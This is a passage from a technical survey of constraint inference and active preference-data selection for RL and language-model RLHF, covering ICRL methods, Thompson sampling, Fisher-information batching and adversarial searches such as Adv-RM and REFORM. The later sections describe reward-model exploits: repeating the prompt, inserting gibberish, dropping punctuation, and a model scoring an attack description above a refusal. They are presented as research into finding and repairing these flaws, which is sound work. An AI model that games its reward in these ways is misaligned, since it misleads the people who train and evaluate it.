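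Zhang and colleagues prove that a positive advantage implies a violation somewhere in the stretch, provided the expert is perfectly optimal and the predictions are exact. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a different gait is faster, the constraint model learns a limit that doesn't exist, and nobody checks the label. The simulator was trained only on expert behaviour, so its errors probably grow as the changes get larger.

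In four simulated mazes, the overlap between CF-KKT's learned unsafe regions and the true ones averaged 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour, reached 0.425. The test counted the 15% of points with the highest constraint values as unsafe for every method, so it measured how well each method located the hazards but not how well it estimated their size. On five simulated robots, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. One four-legged robot broke its limit on about 15 steps in 1,000 with CF-KKT, compared with 82 with ICSDICE, and earned slightly more reward. Three of the robots earned less reward with CF-KKT.

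### Probabilities instead of proofs

A Bayesian learner can treat a detour as evidence of a constraint rather than proof. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) presents a method that infers a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single estimate and accepts suboptimal demonstrations.

In the small grid, suppose the driver chooses between the straight and upper routes by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the reward equal to minus the path cost. An unobstructed driver would then take the upper route 30% of the time. If the learner initially puts the chance of an obstacle at 10%, seeing one detour raises it to 27%, and seeing three raises it to 80%. The calculation assumes that the driver's mistakes are independent, so a driver who always takes the upper route out of habit will convince the learner that there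 is an obstacle even if there is none.

The learner must also turn its probabilities into a limit. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a constraint based on the average belief may be looser than the true one, and proposes inferring a constraint at a chosen level of confidence. Suppose three people have judged a manoeuvre and all called it safe. If every approval rate was equally likely beforehand, the average estimate of the rate is now 80%, but the learner can be 95% confident only that the rate exceeds 47%. After 30 such judgements, the figures rise to 97% and 91%. The cautious limit loosens as evidence accumulates, whereas the average is already high after three judgements.

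Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use synthetic trajectories to reduce epistemic uncertainty in the cost model. They measure this uncertainty by information gain, randomly dropping parts of one network instead of using an ensemble. One generator imitates the expert's trajectories, and another imitates those of the agent being trained. The cost model learns to treat the first generator's trajectories as safe and the second's as unsafe.

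In three small grids where 1% of moves were random, the resulting agent violated constraints in 13%, 9% and 34% of trajectories, compared with 35%, 33% and 45% for an earlier method that learns a distribution over constraints. The agent also planned more cautiously, so it's unclear from these figures how much the generated trajectories contributed. Each generated trajectory is labelled only by which generator produced it. If the agent in training finds a safe route that the expert never used, the second generator may produce more examples of that route, all with the wrong label. Training on them could reinforce the error while lowering the measured uncertainty.

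### Asking for a demonstration near the boundary

An active learner can instead request the evidence it lacks. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) directs requests for help to states where the learned policy might do much worse than it should. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, apply active learning to the constraint itself. They represent it by a Gaussian process, a model that gives every point an estimate and a variance, and repeat these steps:

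1. Draw several plausible constraint functions from the model.
2. On the boundary of each one, find the point with the highest variance.
3. Choose a start and a goal such that the shortest safe path between them should touch the boundary near that point.
4. Ask for a demonstration and update the model.

The expert's path then traces part of the real boundary. In a simulated quadcopter task, the learned constraint classified 99.2% of test points correctly, compared with 94.2% when the starts and goals were random. On three tasks with a simpler vehicle, accuracy was between 99.6% and 100%, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% for random starts and goals. An optimiser produced the demonstrations, so the tests include no human habits or mistakes. A human demonstrator would need the option to refuse a request, because the algorithm accepts some starting points that it estimates are only 30% likely to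 be safe.

### Labelling unfamiliar trajectories

Some tasks have no expert to imitate, but people can still recognise a violation. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), a labeller judges segments of the agent's behaviour and calls a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step. The paper's method, RLSF, copies each segment's label to all its steps and trains a classifier on them. If a state occurs 30 times in safe segments and 50 times in unsafe ones, the classifier gives it a 37.5% chance of being safe and marks it as unsafe, even if the state merely tends to come before an accident.

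This procedure errs only towards caution if the labels are correct and there is enough data. Chirra and colleagues prove that any policy that stays within the limit under the learned cost also does so under the true cost. However, they assume that the labelled data cover every state, so the proof does not apply to unfamiliar regions, where a missed hazard is most likely.

RLSF therefore selects trajectories by novelty. It converts each state into a short binary code and counts the codes in the labelled data. A trajectory goes to the labeller if enough of its states have codes that have not appeared before, so the number of queries falls as the agent settles into familiar behaviour. With about 2,000 trajectories labelled, this worked better than selecting at random or by predictive entropy. But the entropy score was an average over the steps, which can hide a single uncertain step, and each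 result averaged only three runs. The code also depends only on the direction of the state vector. If all of a robot's readings double, including its speed, the state gets the same code and does not count as new.

On seven of eleven benchmark tasks, RLSF came within about 80% of the best result of an agent that knew the true cost. A program supplied all the labels. For limits on position or speed, it gave one label per episode and judged between about 650 and 4,200 episodes. Small obstacles required a label for every step. In one navigation task, the program labelled 7,892 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or nearly eight million steps, far more than people could judge.

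RLSF can also leave a cost model's overestimates of danger uncorrected, because the agent avoids the regions where it would collect the labels needed to correct them. Chirra and colleagues suggest this as one reason why agents that kept only recent feedback became too cautious. When the model underestimates the danger of a region, the agent goes there and the labeller corrects the error, though only after a violation. Synthetic trajectories could help with both kinds of error, because a labeller can judge simulated visits to either kind of region. ReQueST already uses reward-minimising queries to find overestimated dangers.

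### Three places to search

A designer can aim the generator at likely violations, the estimated boundary, or regions where the cost model has no data, and this choice affects which errors remain.

| Target | What the labels correct | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Likely violations | False alarms, and hazards on routes that tempt the agent | The exact edge, and hazards that the model rates as safe and no cheaper route crosses |
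| Points near the estimated boundary | The position and shape of a known hazard | Separate hazards inside the region that the model considers safe |
| Regions without data | Hazards and safe areas that the model has never encountered | Rough edges, and mistakes in regions that count as familiar |

In a corridor of 64 tiles that ends in a staircase, six well-chosen questions are enough to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe tiles if the first tile is safe, the last is unsafe and there is only one boundary. All six questions could miss a single loose tile elsewhere in the corridor, and ruling one out may require checking every tile. Boundary queries are efficient because they rely on the learner already knowing roughly where the hazards are.

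Trajectories near a boundary are also the hardest to judge. Kazantzidis and colleagues' labellers differed mainly over borderline driving, so answers to extra questions there may reflect a labeller's caution more than the danger. For many hazards, setting a margin of safety takes less labelling than finding the exact edge. Some of the early labels should go to unfamiliar regions, since a precise boundary around one hazard does not protect against another.

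Some regions will remain unlabelled, and the agent still needs a rule for them. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the choice between policies that avoid everything outside the demonstrations and policies that enter doubtful states because the expected reward is high. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020), the robot takes its remaining uncertainty about the constraint into account when planning and accepts only a limited chance of violating it. The estimate of that chance depends on the robot's model of the possible constraints. If every constraint the robot considers plausible leaves out the loose tile, its planned route across the tile will appear to carry no risk.

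## Generating uncertain responses for language-model preference data

Most of the searches described so far adjust continuous values, such as a car's position or the weight on a reward feature. Text is discrete, so a search cannot easily follow gradients from one response to a more informative one. Researchers instead have a language model write several responses to each prompt. A reward model that estimates its own uncertainty scores pairs of these responses, and a labeller compares the two responses in the pair with the best score. The researchers then retrain the reward model, and often the language model too, and repeat the process.

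The generator is usually the policy itself, which keeps the queries readable and relevant without an extra realism term. But this limits the candidates to responses the policy tends to produce. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) points out that a language model can use human feedback only on responses it generates. If it gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 responses, a set of 16 candidates will include that answer 0.16% of the time, and a set of 100 about 1% of the time. ReQueST could place an agent directly beside a trap, but selection among samples can find a dangerous answer only if the policy happens to generate it.

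### Two responses that could each be the best

Double Thompson sampling draws one reward model at random from the posterior and picks the response that this model scores highest. It then draws another reward model and picks a second response in the same way. If the two responses are the same, it draws again. Dwaracherla and colleagues allowed 30 attempts, after which the algorithm picked the second response at random.

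Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. The language model writes four responses, and three equally likely reward models score them as follows:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brief, correct instructions | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B: the same instructions with explanations | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C: advice about a different stain | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| D: an apology and no advice | −4 | −1 | −3 |

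Models 1 and 3 score A highest and model 2 scores B highest, so double Thompson sampling selects A and B for comparison. Infomax selects the pair with the highest variance in predicted preference. This is C and D, because the models' predictions differ more on which of these two poor responses is worse. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the best response under one draw with the worst response under another, and most often selects A and D.

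| Rule | Likeliest pair | Predicted chance that the first wins | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infomax | C and D | 0.95, 0.05, 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Double Thompson sampling | A and B | 0.73, 0.27, 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | A and D | 1.00, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.02 |

Comparing A and B reveals less about the reward function than comparing C and D, but it directly compares the two responses that could be the best. With only three reward models, comparing C and D also helps the assistant choose between A and B, because if D wins, model 2 becomes the most likely and B overtakes A. In a larger set of models, the scores of poor responses may be unrelated to the scores of good ones, and a label on C and D would then not help with that choice.

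In the 2024 experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues, Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, wrote the candidate responses. A much larger model labeled the pairs in place of people. Its labels were noisy, and it gave the same answer only about 62% of the time when it judged the same pair twice. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000. The experiments used the reward model to pick the best of 100 responses and did not train the language model itself, so they did not show whether full training would also need fewer labels.

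### What a tenfold saving measures

Two years later, several of the same researchers returned to the problem in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). They updated a 9-billion-parameter language model while collecting labels from a simulated labeller. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and they used an ensemble of 100 small networks to select the pair with the highest variance. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system matched ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. They extrapolate to a thousandfold gain in label efficiency at a million labels.

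The tenfold saving combines the benefits of choosing which responses to compare, updating the models continually, and changing the training rule in a way that stopped performance from collapsing. The offline baseline collected all its labels on responses from the original language model. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that updated both models after every 64 labels but picked the two responses to compare at random. It did much better than the baseline, though not as well as the version that used uncertainty to choose them.

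The selection rule here is infomax, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. The difference may be due to the language model now improving along with the reward model, which made responses like C and D rarer among the candidates. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the model had to classify the sentiment of a comment. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, while the pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

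### Choosing a batch by Fisher information

Scoring each pair separately can fill a batch with near-duplicates. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, avoid this with a method from the statistics of experimental design. They treat the last hidden layer of the reward model as a list of features $\Phi$. If $d_i$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted chance that the first wins, the Fisher information of a batch is

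$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top.$$

The formula estimates how precisely the answers would determine the final layer's weights. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win and 0.05 when one has a 95% chance, so the formula gives more weight to close comparisons. Two identical responses contribute nothing because $d_i$ is then zero, which avoids the main flaw of predictive entropy.

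The D-optimal rule picks the batch whose Fisher information has the largest determinant. Suppose the only features are length and politeness, and the two responses in each pair are equally likely to be preferred. If both pairs in a batch differ by one unit of length alone, the determinant is zero because the labels provide no information about politeness. If one pair differs by one unit of length and the other by one unit of politeness, the determinant is $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$. A second version of the rule adds the Fisher information from earlier labels, so it favors new pairs that address the remaining uncertainty.

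Shen and colleagues tested eight methods with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, each method selected 125 to 1,000 of 20,000 pairs for a gold reward model to label. The two D-optimal rules ranked new responses more accurately than the alternatives, and their results varied less between runs. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining worked better still. The rules depend on the features in the model's last layer, so if those features do not represent a difference that people care about, the rules cannot favor pairs that show it.

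Comparing responses to different prompts also helped in most cases. These comparisons can determine the constant in the reward that same-prompt comparisons leave free to vary between prompts. A reward model can easily produce these labels, but a person may find it odd to choose between cleaning advice and a poem.

*Reviving The Classics* covers only a general-purpose rule. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) goes further in theory, with a design whose guaranteed number of labels depends on how hard the particular problem is rather than on the worst case.

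### When lopsided comparisons train better

Rules that select lopsided pairs performed best in the broadest comparison of selection rules so far, although Shen and colleagues liken such a pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 language models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, respond to about 60,000 prompts. Each rule picked one pair of responses per prompt, and a large language model judged which was better.

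Melikidze and colleagues then used each set of labels to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. The table shows the average quality of the responses, from 1 to 5, and the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks that score from 0 to 1. DeltaUCB picks the pair for which a clear win looks most likely under optimistic assumptions.

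| Selection rule | Quality of preferred response | Quality of rejected response | Gain for language model | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

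Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection on both measures. It found excellent responses, but pairs of excellent responses gave DPO little to learn from. (Their version draws a separate score for each response from its range of uncertainty, whereas the 2024 version draws a whole reward model.)

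With the two rules that seek large gaps, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better language model than 60,000 random pairs. Much of this gain comes from one benchmark, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses. Without that benchmark, the average gain is 0.083 for double reversed Thompson sampling and 0.036 for random selection. Reward models benefited less and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on a full dataset without active selection.

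The reward model that selected the pairs was built on Skywork Reward V2, an existing reward model, so it could probably tell good responses from bad ones before it was trained on any new labels. The label count doesn't include this earlier training, so a designer who starts with no reward model would probably save fewer labels.

The rules also work better when the pool includes bad responses. When Melikidze and colleagues kept only the 15 largest language models in the pool, performance fell substantially, while a pool of the five largest and five smallest did about as well as all 30. A single policy that samples its own candidates may not produce responses that differ this much in quality, which could be one reason lopsided pairs did well here but not in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

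A pair of responses can therefore be good training data without being an informative question. In the carpet example, training on the pair A and D might help a language model a lot in writing helpful responses, but the answer gives only 0.02 bits of information about which reward model is right. Benchmark scores mostly reflect the training value, so they are weak evidence of how well a rule works for finding out what people think of a doubtful case.

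### Conditions under which random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection for language models that generated new responses throughout DPO training. The models had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and each training set started from 10,000 examples. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model to the starting model in the harmlessness tests, averaged over three runs. The same judge labelled the training pairs.

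| Language model | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma, 2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Skywork | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | Skywork | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Gemma, 2B | Skywork | 73.6% | 72.7% |

Active selection also made each cycle of labelling and training take 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that fresh responses from a well-pretrained model are already varied and relevant, which leaves little for a selection rule to improve.

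Their active method is a weak test of uncertainty, though, because neither of its two steps measures epistemic uncertainty. The first step picks the prompts with the least predictable responses, but a request for a poem has unpredictable responses no matter how many labels the model has learned from. The second step picks the pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the language model's own probabilities.

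The active method did help when training was fragile. With Gemma and a judge called Beaver, random selection lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points because some runs collapsed, while active selection preserved its abilities. A collapsed model can still have a high win rate. In one example, Gemma gave only empty responses after training, and the judge still preferred it to the starting model more than 70% of the time.

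Theory gives another condition. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the language model before training. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses to a prompt, and the learned reward scores one of them higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the policy gives the lower-rated response 27% of the time, so labellers keep seeing it and can correct a mistaken score. With $\beta = 0.1$, that response appears about once in 22,000 samples.

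*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that a learner doesn't need an exploration bonus in this setting. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) adds that the policy's own randomness is enough when the penalty is strong, but that deliberate exploration gives a better guarantee as the penalty weakens. These results concern performance under the penalised objective, which gives little weight to responses that the reference model almost never produces, so they don't guarantee anything about the reward of those responses.

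Other experiments favour active selection. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023), active selection consistently beat random selection across several models and datasets, especially late in training. *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports that selection methods perform more alike when labels are very noisy or the language model is larger, and that the most useful data differ between models. Random selection is therefore a sensible default for refining a capable assistant on ordinary prompts, but random pairs will seldom include a rare kind of response that the reward model misjudges.

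### Labels from the reward model itself

A human labeller may seem unnecessary when a reward model can already tell which response in a lopsided pair is better. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) labelled such pairs without one. They trained a preference model on human labels, sampled 64 responses to each new prompt, and used the model to pick the best as the winner and the worst as the loser. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and an equal number of human-labelled ones.

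The table shows the results for summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy is the share of held-out human choices that the reward model predicts correctly. The win rate is how often a separate model, trained on held-out human labels, rated the reward model's highest-scoring summary out of 64 above an ordinary one.

| Training data | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
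| Plus two random responses, self-labelled | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best and random responses, self-labelled | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best and worst of 64, self-labelled | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The carpet example shows why the choice of pair matters. On average, the three reward models give C a 58% chance of beating D, so plain self-training would record C as the winner. The table shows how each model's probability changes if the learner treats such a label as a real answer.

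| Self-assigned label | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A beats D | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| C beats D | 55% | 3% | 42% |

The label on C and D nearly rules out model 2, even though nobody has judged that pair. The models already agree about A and D, so the label on that pair does little harm but also adds almost no information.

Strictly, neither label contains any evidence. Let $\omega$ be the true reward function, $D$ the human labels so far and $\ell$ a label that the learner computes from $D$. Once the responses are fixed, $\ell$ depends on $\omega$ only through $D$, so

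$$I(\omega; \ell \mid D) = 0.$$

An ideal Bayesian learner would not change its beliefs at all.

Neural networks don't learn everything that human labels imply, and self-labelling can help them learn more of it. The preference model in the experiment compared two summaries directly and predicted 72.5% of human choices. An ordinary reward model, which scores each summary alone, predicted 70.9% after training on the same human labels. When it was also trained on pairs labelled by the preference model, it matched that model's accuracy. The new pairs also consisted of text from the current language model, the kind of text the reward model would later have to score. Pace and colleagues suggest this is one reason their method sometimes helped more than the same number of extra human labels, which compared responses from other sources.

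The gains were smaller when the first preference model was less accurate. Pace and colleagues prove that if its predicted probabilities are never off by more than $\epsilon$, the self-assigned label is correct with a probability of at least $1 - 2\epsilon$ as the number of samples grows. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, that probability is at least 90%. But the error limit must hold for every pair of responses, including unfamiliar ones. If the preference model gives an answer with invented references a 95% chance of winning when people would prefer it only 20% of the time, $\epsilon$ is at least 0.75, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

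Choosing the best of 64 responses also tends to favor those the preference model overrates. Pace and colleagues acknowledge this risk but saw no sign of it with up to 64 samples. When they repeated the procedure several times, the chosen summaries kept scoring higher on the separate model, but part of the gain in predicting human choices disappeared.

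## Adversarial search for responses a reward model overrates

Choosing the response a reward model scores highest out of many can accidentally select an overrated one. A designer can also search for overrated responses deliberately, to correct the reward model before a language model learns to exploit it.

This search looks for responses that a reward model scores too highly, whether or not its predictions are uncertain. Suppose someone again asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and one response simply repeats the question. If three reward models each give that response a 0.95 chance of beating correct instructions, their predictions agree, so an acquisition function based on uncertainty would never pick this comparison. Yet a person's judgment of it would correct all three models, and a language model trained on any of them could learn to repeat questions.

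### From a human check to a second reward model

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) proposed searching for errors of this kind with "adversarial reward functions". An ordinary reward function is static and cannot respond when an agent exploits it, so the paper suggested making the reward function an agent too. This checking agent would look for scenarios that the learning system rates highly but a human labels as low reward. The paper added that it would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks.

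ReQueST's reward-maximising queries are a simple version of this idea, but once the reward model is fairly good, many of them just show good behaviour. Finding mistakes more often requires another sign that a response is bad, and asking a person at every step would be slow.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model for this purpose. Their method, Adv-RM, works as follows:

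1. Take the target reward model $R_1$ and a second reward model $R_2$, and rescale both so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Use reinforcement learning to train a language model, the adversarial policy, to write responses that score high under $R_1$ and low under $R_2$.
3. Keep only the most extreme of these responses.
4. Pair each one with an ordinary response to the same prompt, and label the adversarial response "rejected".
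5. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original human preferences, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack that one in turn.

The adversarial policy's reward for writing response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target model gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues tried 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$ and used a penalty $C$ of 25. The invented scores below show the effect for $\lambda = 10$ and a threshold of 0.

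| Response | Target model | Second model | Plain difference | Adv-RM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, correct instructions | 4 | 1 | 3 | −6 |
| The question repeated | 0.5 | −2 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| Random characters | −1 | −4 | 3 | −26 |

The plain difference is larger for the correct instructions than for the repeated question, but both models rate the instructions above average and differ only in how far above. Giving the second model ten times as much weight steers the search towards responses that the second model rates very low. The threshold excludes the random characters, which the target model already rates as poor.

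A filter then keeps a response only if its value of $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses (a z-score above 1.96). If ordinary responses have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 9, the repeated question has a z-score of 2.3 and passes.

All three parts matter. In one test, the full method succeeded 93% of the time. The success rate fell to 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights, and 0% without the threshold.

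However, because the second model is weighted so heavily, the search may miss the errors that ordinary training would exploit first. A response that the target model rates at 3 and the second model at −0.5 gets an Adv-RM score of 8, well below the repeated question's 20.5, even though training a language model on the target model would favor the response rated at 3.

### How often the attacks succeed

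In their synthetic experiments, Bukharin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, which stood in for human judgement. The target and second models each had 8 billion parameters and learned from the gold model's labels. They differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data.

An attack passed the standard test if the target model ranked the adversarial response above an ordinary one and the gold model ranked it below. The strict test required the target model to score the adversarial response above average and the gold model to score it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The table shows the results on held-out prompts.

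| Attack | Standard test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the target model for too long | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |

Adv-RM had four attempts per prompt, while the synonym and style attacks had 50. The third row is the closest to a reward-maximising query. The responses there were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting, so a high score alone was a poor way to find the target model's mistakes.

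Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models. Four annotators, who did not know which attack had produced which response, judged 50 pairs of responses for each method, and two language models judged a larger set. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the adversarial response was worse than the ordinary one.

| Target reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
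|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The paper's summary gives a success rate of over 80% for all three, but with human judges the rate for the largest model was slightly below that. The other attacks reached at most 24% with human judges. The low figure from Llama 405B may mean that it also overrated some adversarial responses, a possibility Bukharin and colleagues raise.

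Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so a designer cannot rely on a list of exploits found on other models.

### Disagreement and quality

Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement between the two reward models predicted the gold reward. The correlation was only −0.05 among ordinary responses, but −0.70 among adversarial ones, where responses with more disagreement were usually worse. The target model's scores were similar in both sets, so they do not explain the difference in correlation.

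The direction of the disagreement is probably part of the explanation. When two models disagree about an ordinary response, either may be overrating it. Adv-RM keeps the target model's score up and pushes the second model's score down, so a large gap always means the second model rates the response much lower.

Disagreement is therefore more useful for detecting extreme cases than for ranking ordinary ones. Some training methods subtract a penalty proportional to the ensemble's disagreement, which may mostly add noise on ordinary responses. The case for asking people about ordinary responses on which reward models disagree is still as strong, because a label on a good response can be as informative as a label on a bad one. But a program should not assume such responses are bad.

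### "Rejected" without a human check

Adv-RM makes that assumption for the extreme cases. Its "chosen" response comes from the ordinary language model and scores above average under the target model. Its "rejected" response is the adversarial one. Nobody reads either response before training. The reasoning is that a response unlike anything a decent language model writes is probably poor, especially if the second reward model scores it very low.

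The label is wrong if the second reward model is the one making the mistake. Suppose the adversarial policy finds a correct answer to the carpet question that is only seven words long. The target model rates it slightly above average, but the second model has learned to prefer long answers and rates it very low. Adv-RM would record the short answer as rejected, and retraining would teach the target model the second model's bias. Unusual but good responses are the most exposed to this error, and they are also cases on which human judgement would be most useful. (Responses that both reward models overrate never enter the data at all.)

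For Nemotron-4 340B, human annotators did not confirm the label on 21% of the pairs. Some of those pairs may have been ties, but others could have wrong labels. Bukharin and colleagues' own training data probably contained fewer errors, because they retrained only 8-billion-parameter reward models, and their attacks on those models nearly always succeeded in the synthetic setting.

They considered it too expensive and difficult to use human annotators the way Amodei and colleagues had suggested. Checking only the finished pairs would take much less work. At one minute each, a person could judge 1,000 pairs in about 17 hours. The check would also turn the adversarial responses into real queries.

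### What retraining achieved

After two rounds of retraining, Adv-RM's attack no longer worked on the new reward model. Language models trained with the repaired reward models could also train for longer before their quality fell. The paper reports about three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model, or two to three times as many in the experiments on real preference data. The main benefit was stability, since the best quality reached in the synthetic experiments was only slightly higher.

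After the repair, the reward model scored 84.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 83.3% before, so the repair did not make it worse at its usual task. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs reduced performance, perhaps because the adversarial policy's responses resemble each other and the reward model overfits to them.

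### Searching with the reward model itself

Adv-RM needs a second reward model that is right where the first is wrong. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search without one. Their method, REFORM, starts from a language model that tends to write bad responses, which they obtain by training on preferences with the labels reversed. If $\pi^-$ is this language model, the search builds a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it takes the five most probable tokens and picks the one that maximises

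$$r(x, \text{text so far} + \text{token}) + \alpha \log \pi^-(\text{token}).$$

The first term raises the reward model's score, the second keeps the text readable, and the constant $\alpha$ balances the two. The result should be a bad response with a high score.

REFORM also searches in the opposite direction, starting from a language model trained on the normal labels and looking for good responses with low scores. In one example, a user asks how to launch a cyberattack on a bank. The search produced a refusal with erratic spelling and capital letters, which scored −1.2, while a response describing methods of attack scored 2.1. A reward model with this fault could teach a language model to help with the attack.

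Pathmanathan and Huang searched for variants of only 5% of the training pairs. They chose the pairs with the lowest loss, which the reward model already ranks correctly by the widest margin, because earlier work suggested that such pairs strongly influence training. Uncertainty sampling would not have selected them. REFORM keeps a variant if the reward model scores a bad variant above the original good response or a good variant below the original bad one. It then trains a new reward model on the old and new pairs.

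| Dataset | Original pairs | Pairs with REFORM | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH (helpful and harmless responses) | 42,537 | 46,790 | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| PKU BeaverTails (safety) | 73,907 | 81,297 | 68.8% | 67.0% |

Each test set had only 512 pairs, so chance could explain both drops in accuracy. But training from scratch was essential. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead fine-tuned the existing BeaverTails reward model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

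The robustness tests padded responses with extra text, capitalised harmful words, repeated harmful phrases and misspelled them. On average, the repaired reward models lost less accuracy than ordinary ones, though they did slightly worse with capital letters. They also did better than models trained with RRM, which adds comparisons with responses to unrelated prompts and used about seven times as many training pairs.

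The search was most useful for finding good responses that the reward model underrated. Random edits and prompts based on a list of likely attributes found bad responses that the model overrated about as well as the search did. When the search chose from more than five tokens at each step, it found more overrated responses, but they were harder to read.

REFORM also labels each example automatically, according to which language model produced it, so if the model trained on reversed labels writes a harmless answer, the new reward model learns to reject it. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 assess samples of the generated responses, and they suggest that people could label the examples in practice.

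### Biases described in words

A set of bad responses does not explain what the reward model likes about them. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for descriptions instead of single responses. They define a bias as a feature that raises a reward model's average score but makes a judge less likely to prefer the response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as the judge in place of people. The search has four steps:

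1. A language model reads sampled responses with their scores and proposes features that might explain high scores.
2. Another language model rewrites responses to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model and the judge evaluate both versions.
4. A language model proposes variations on the most promising features, and the process repeats.

Wang and colleagues applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 ranking. One of the biases they found developed over several rounds, on prompts that asked for the assistant's opinion about politics:

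| Round | Feature | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
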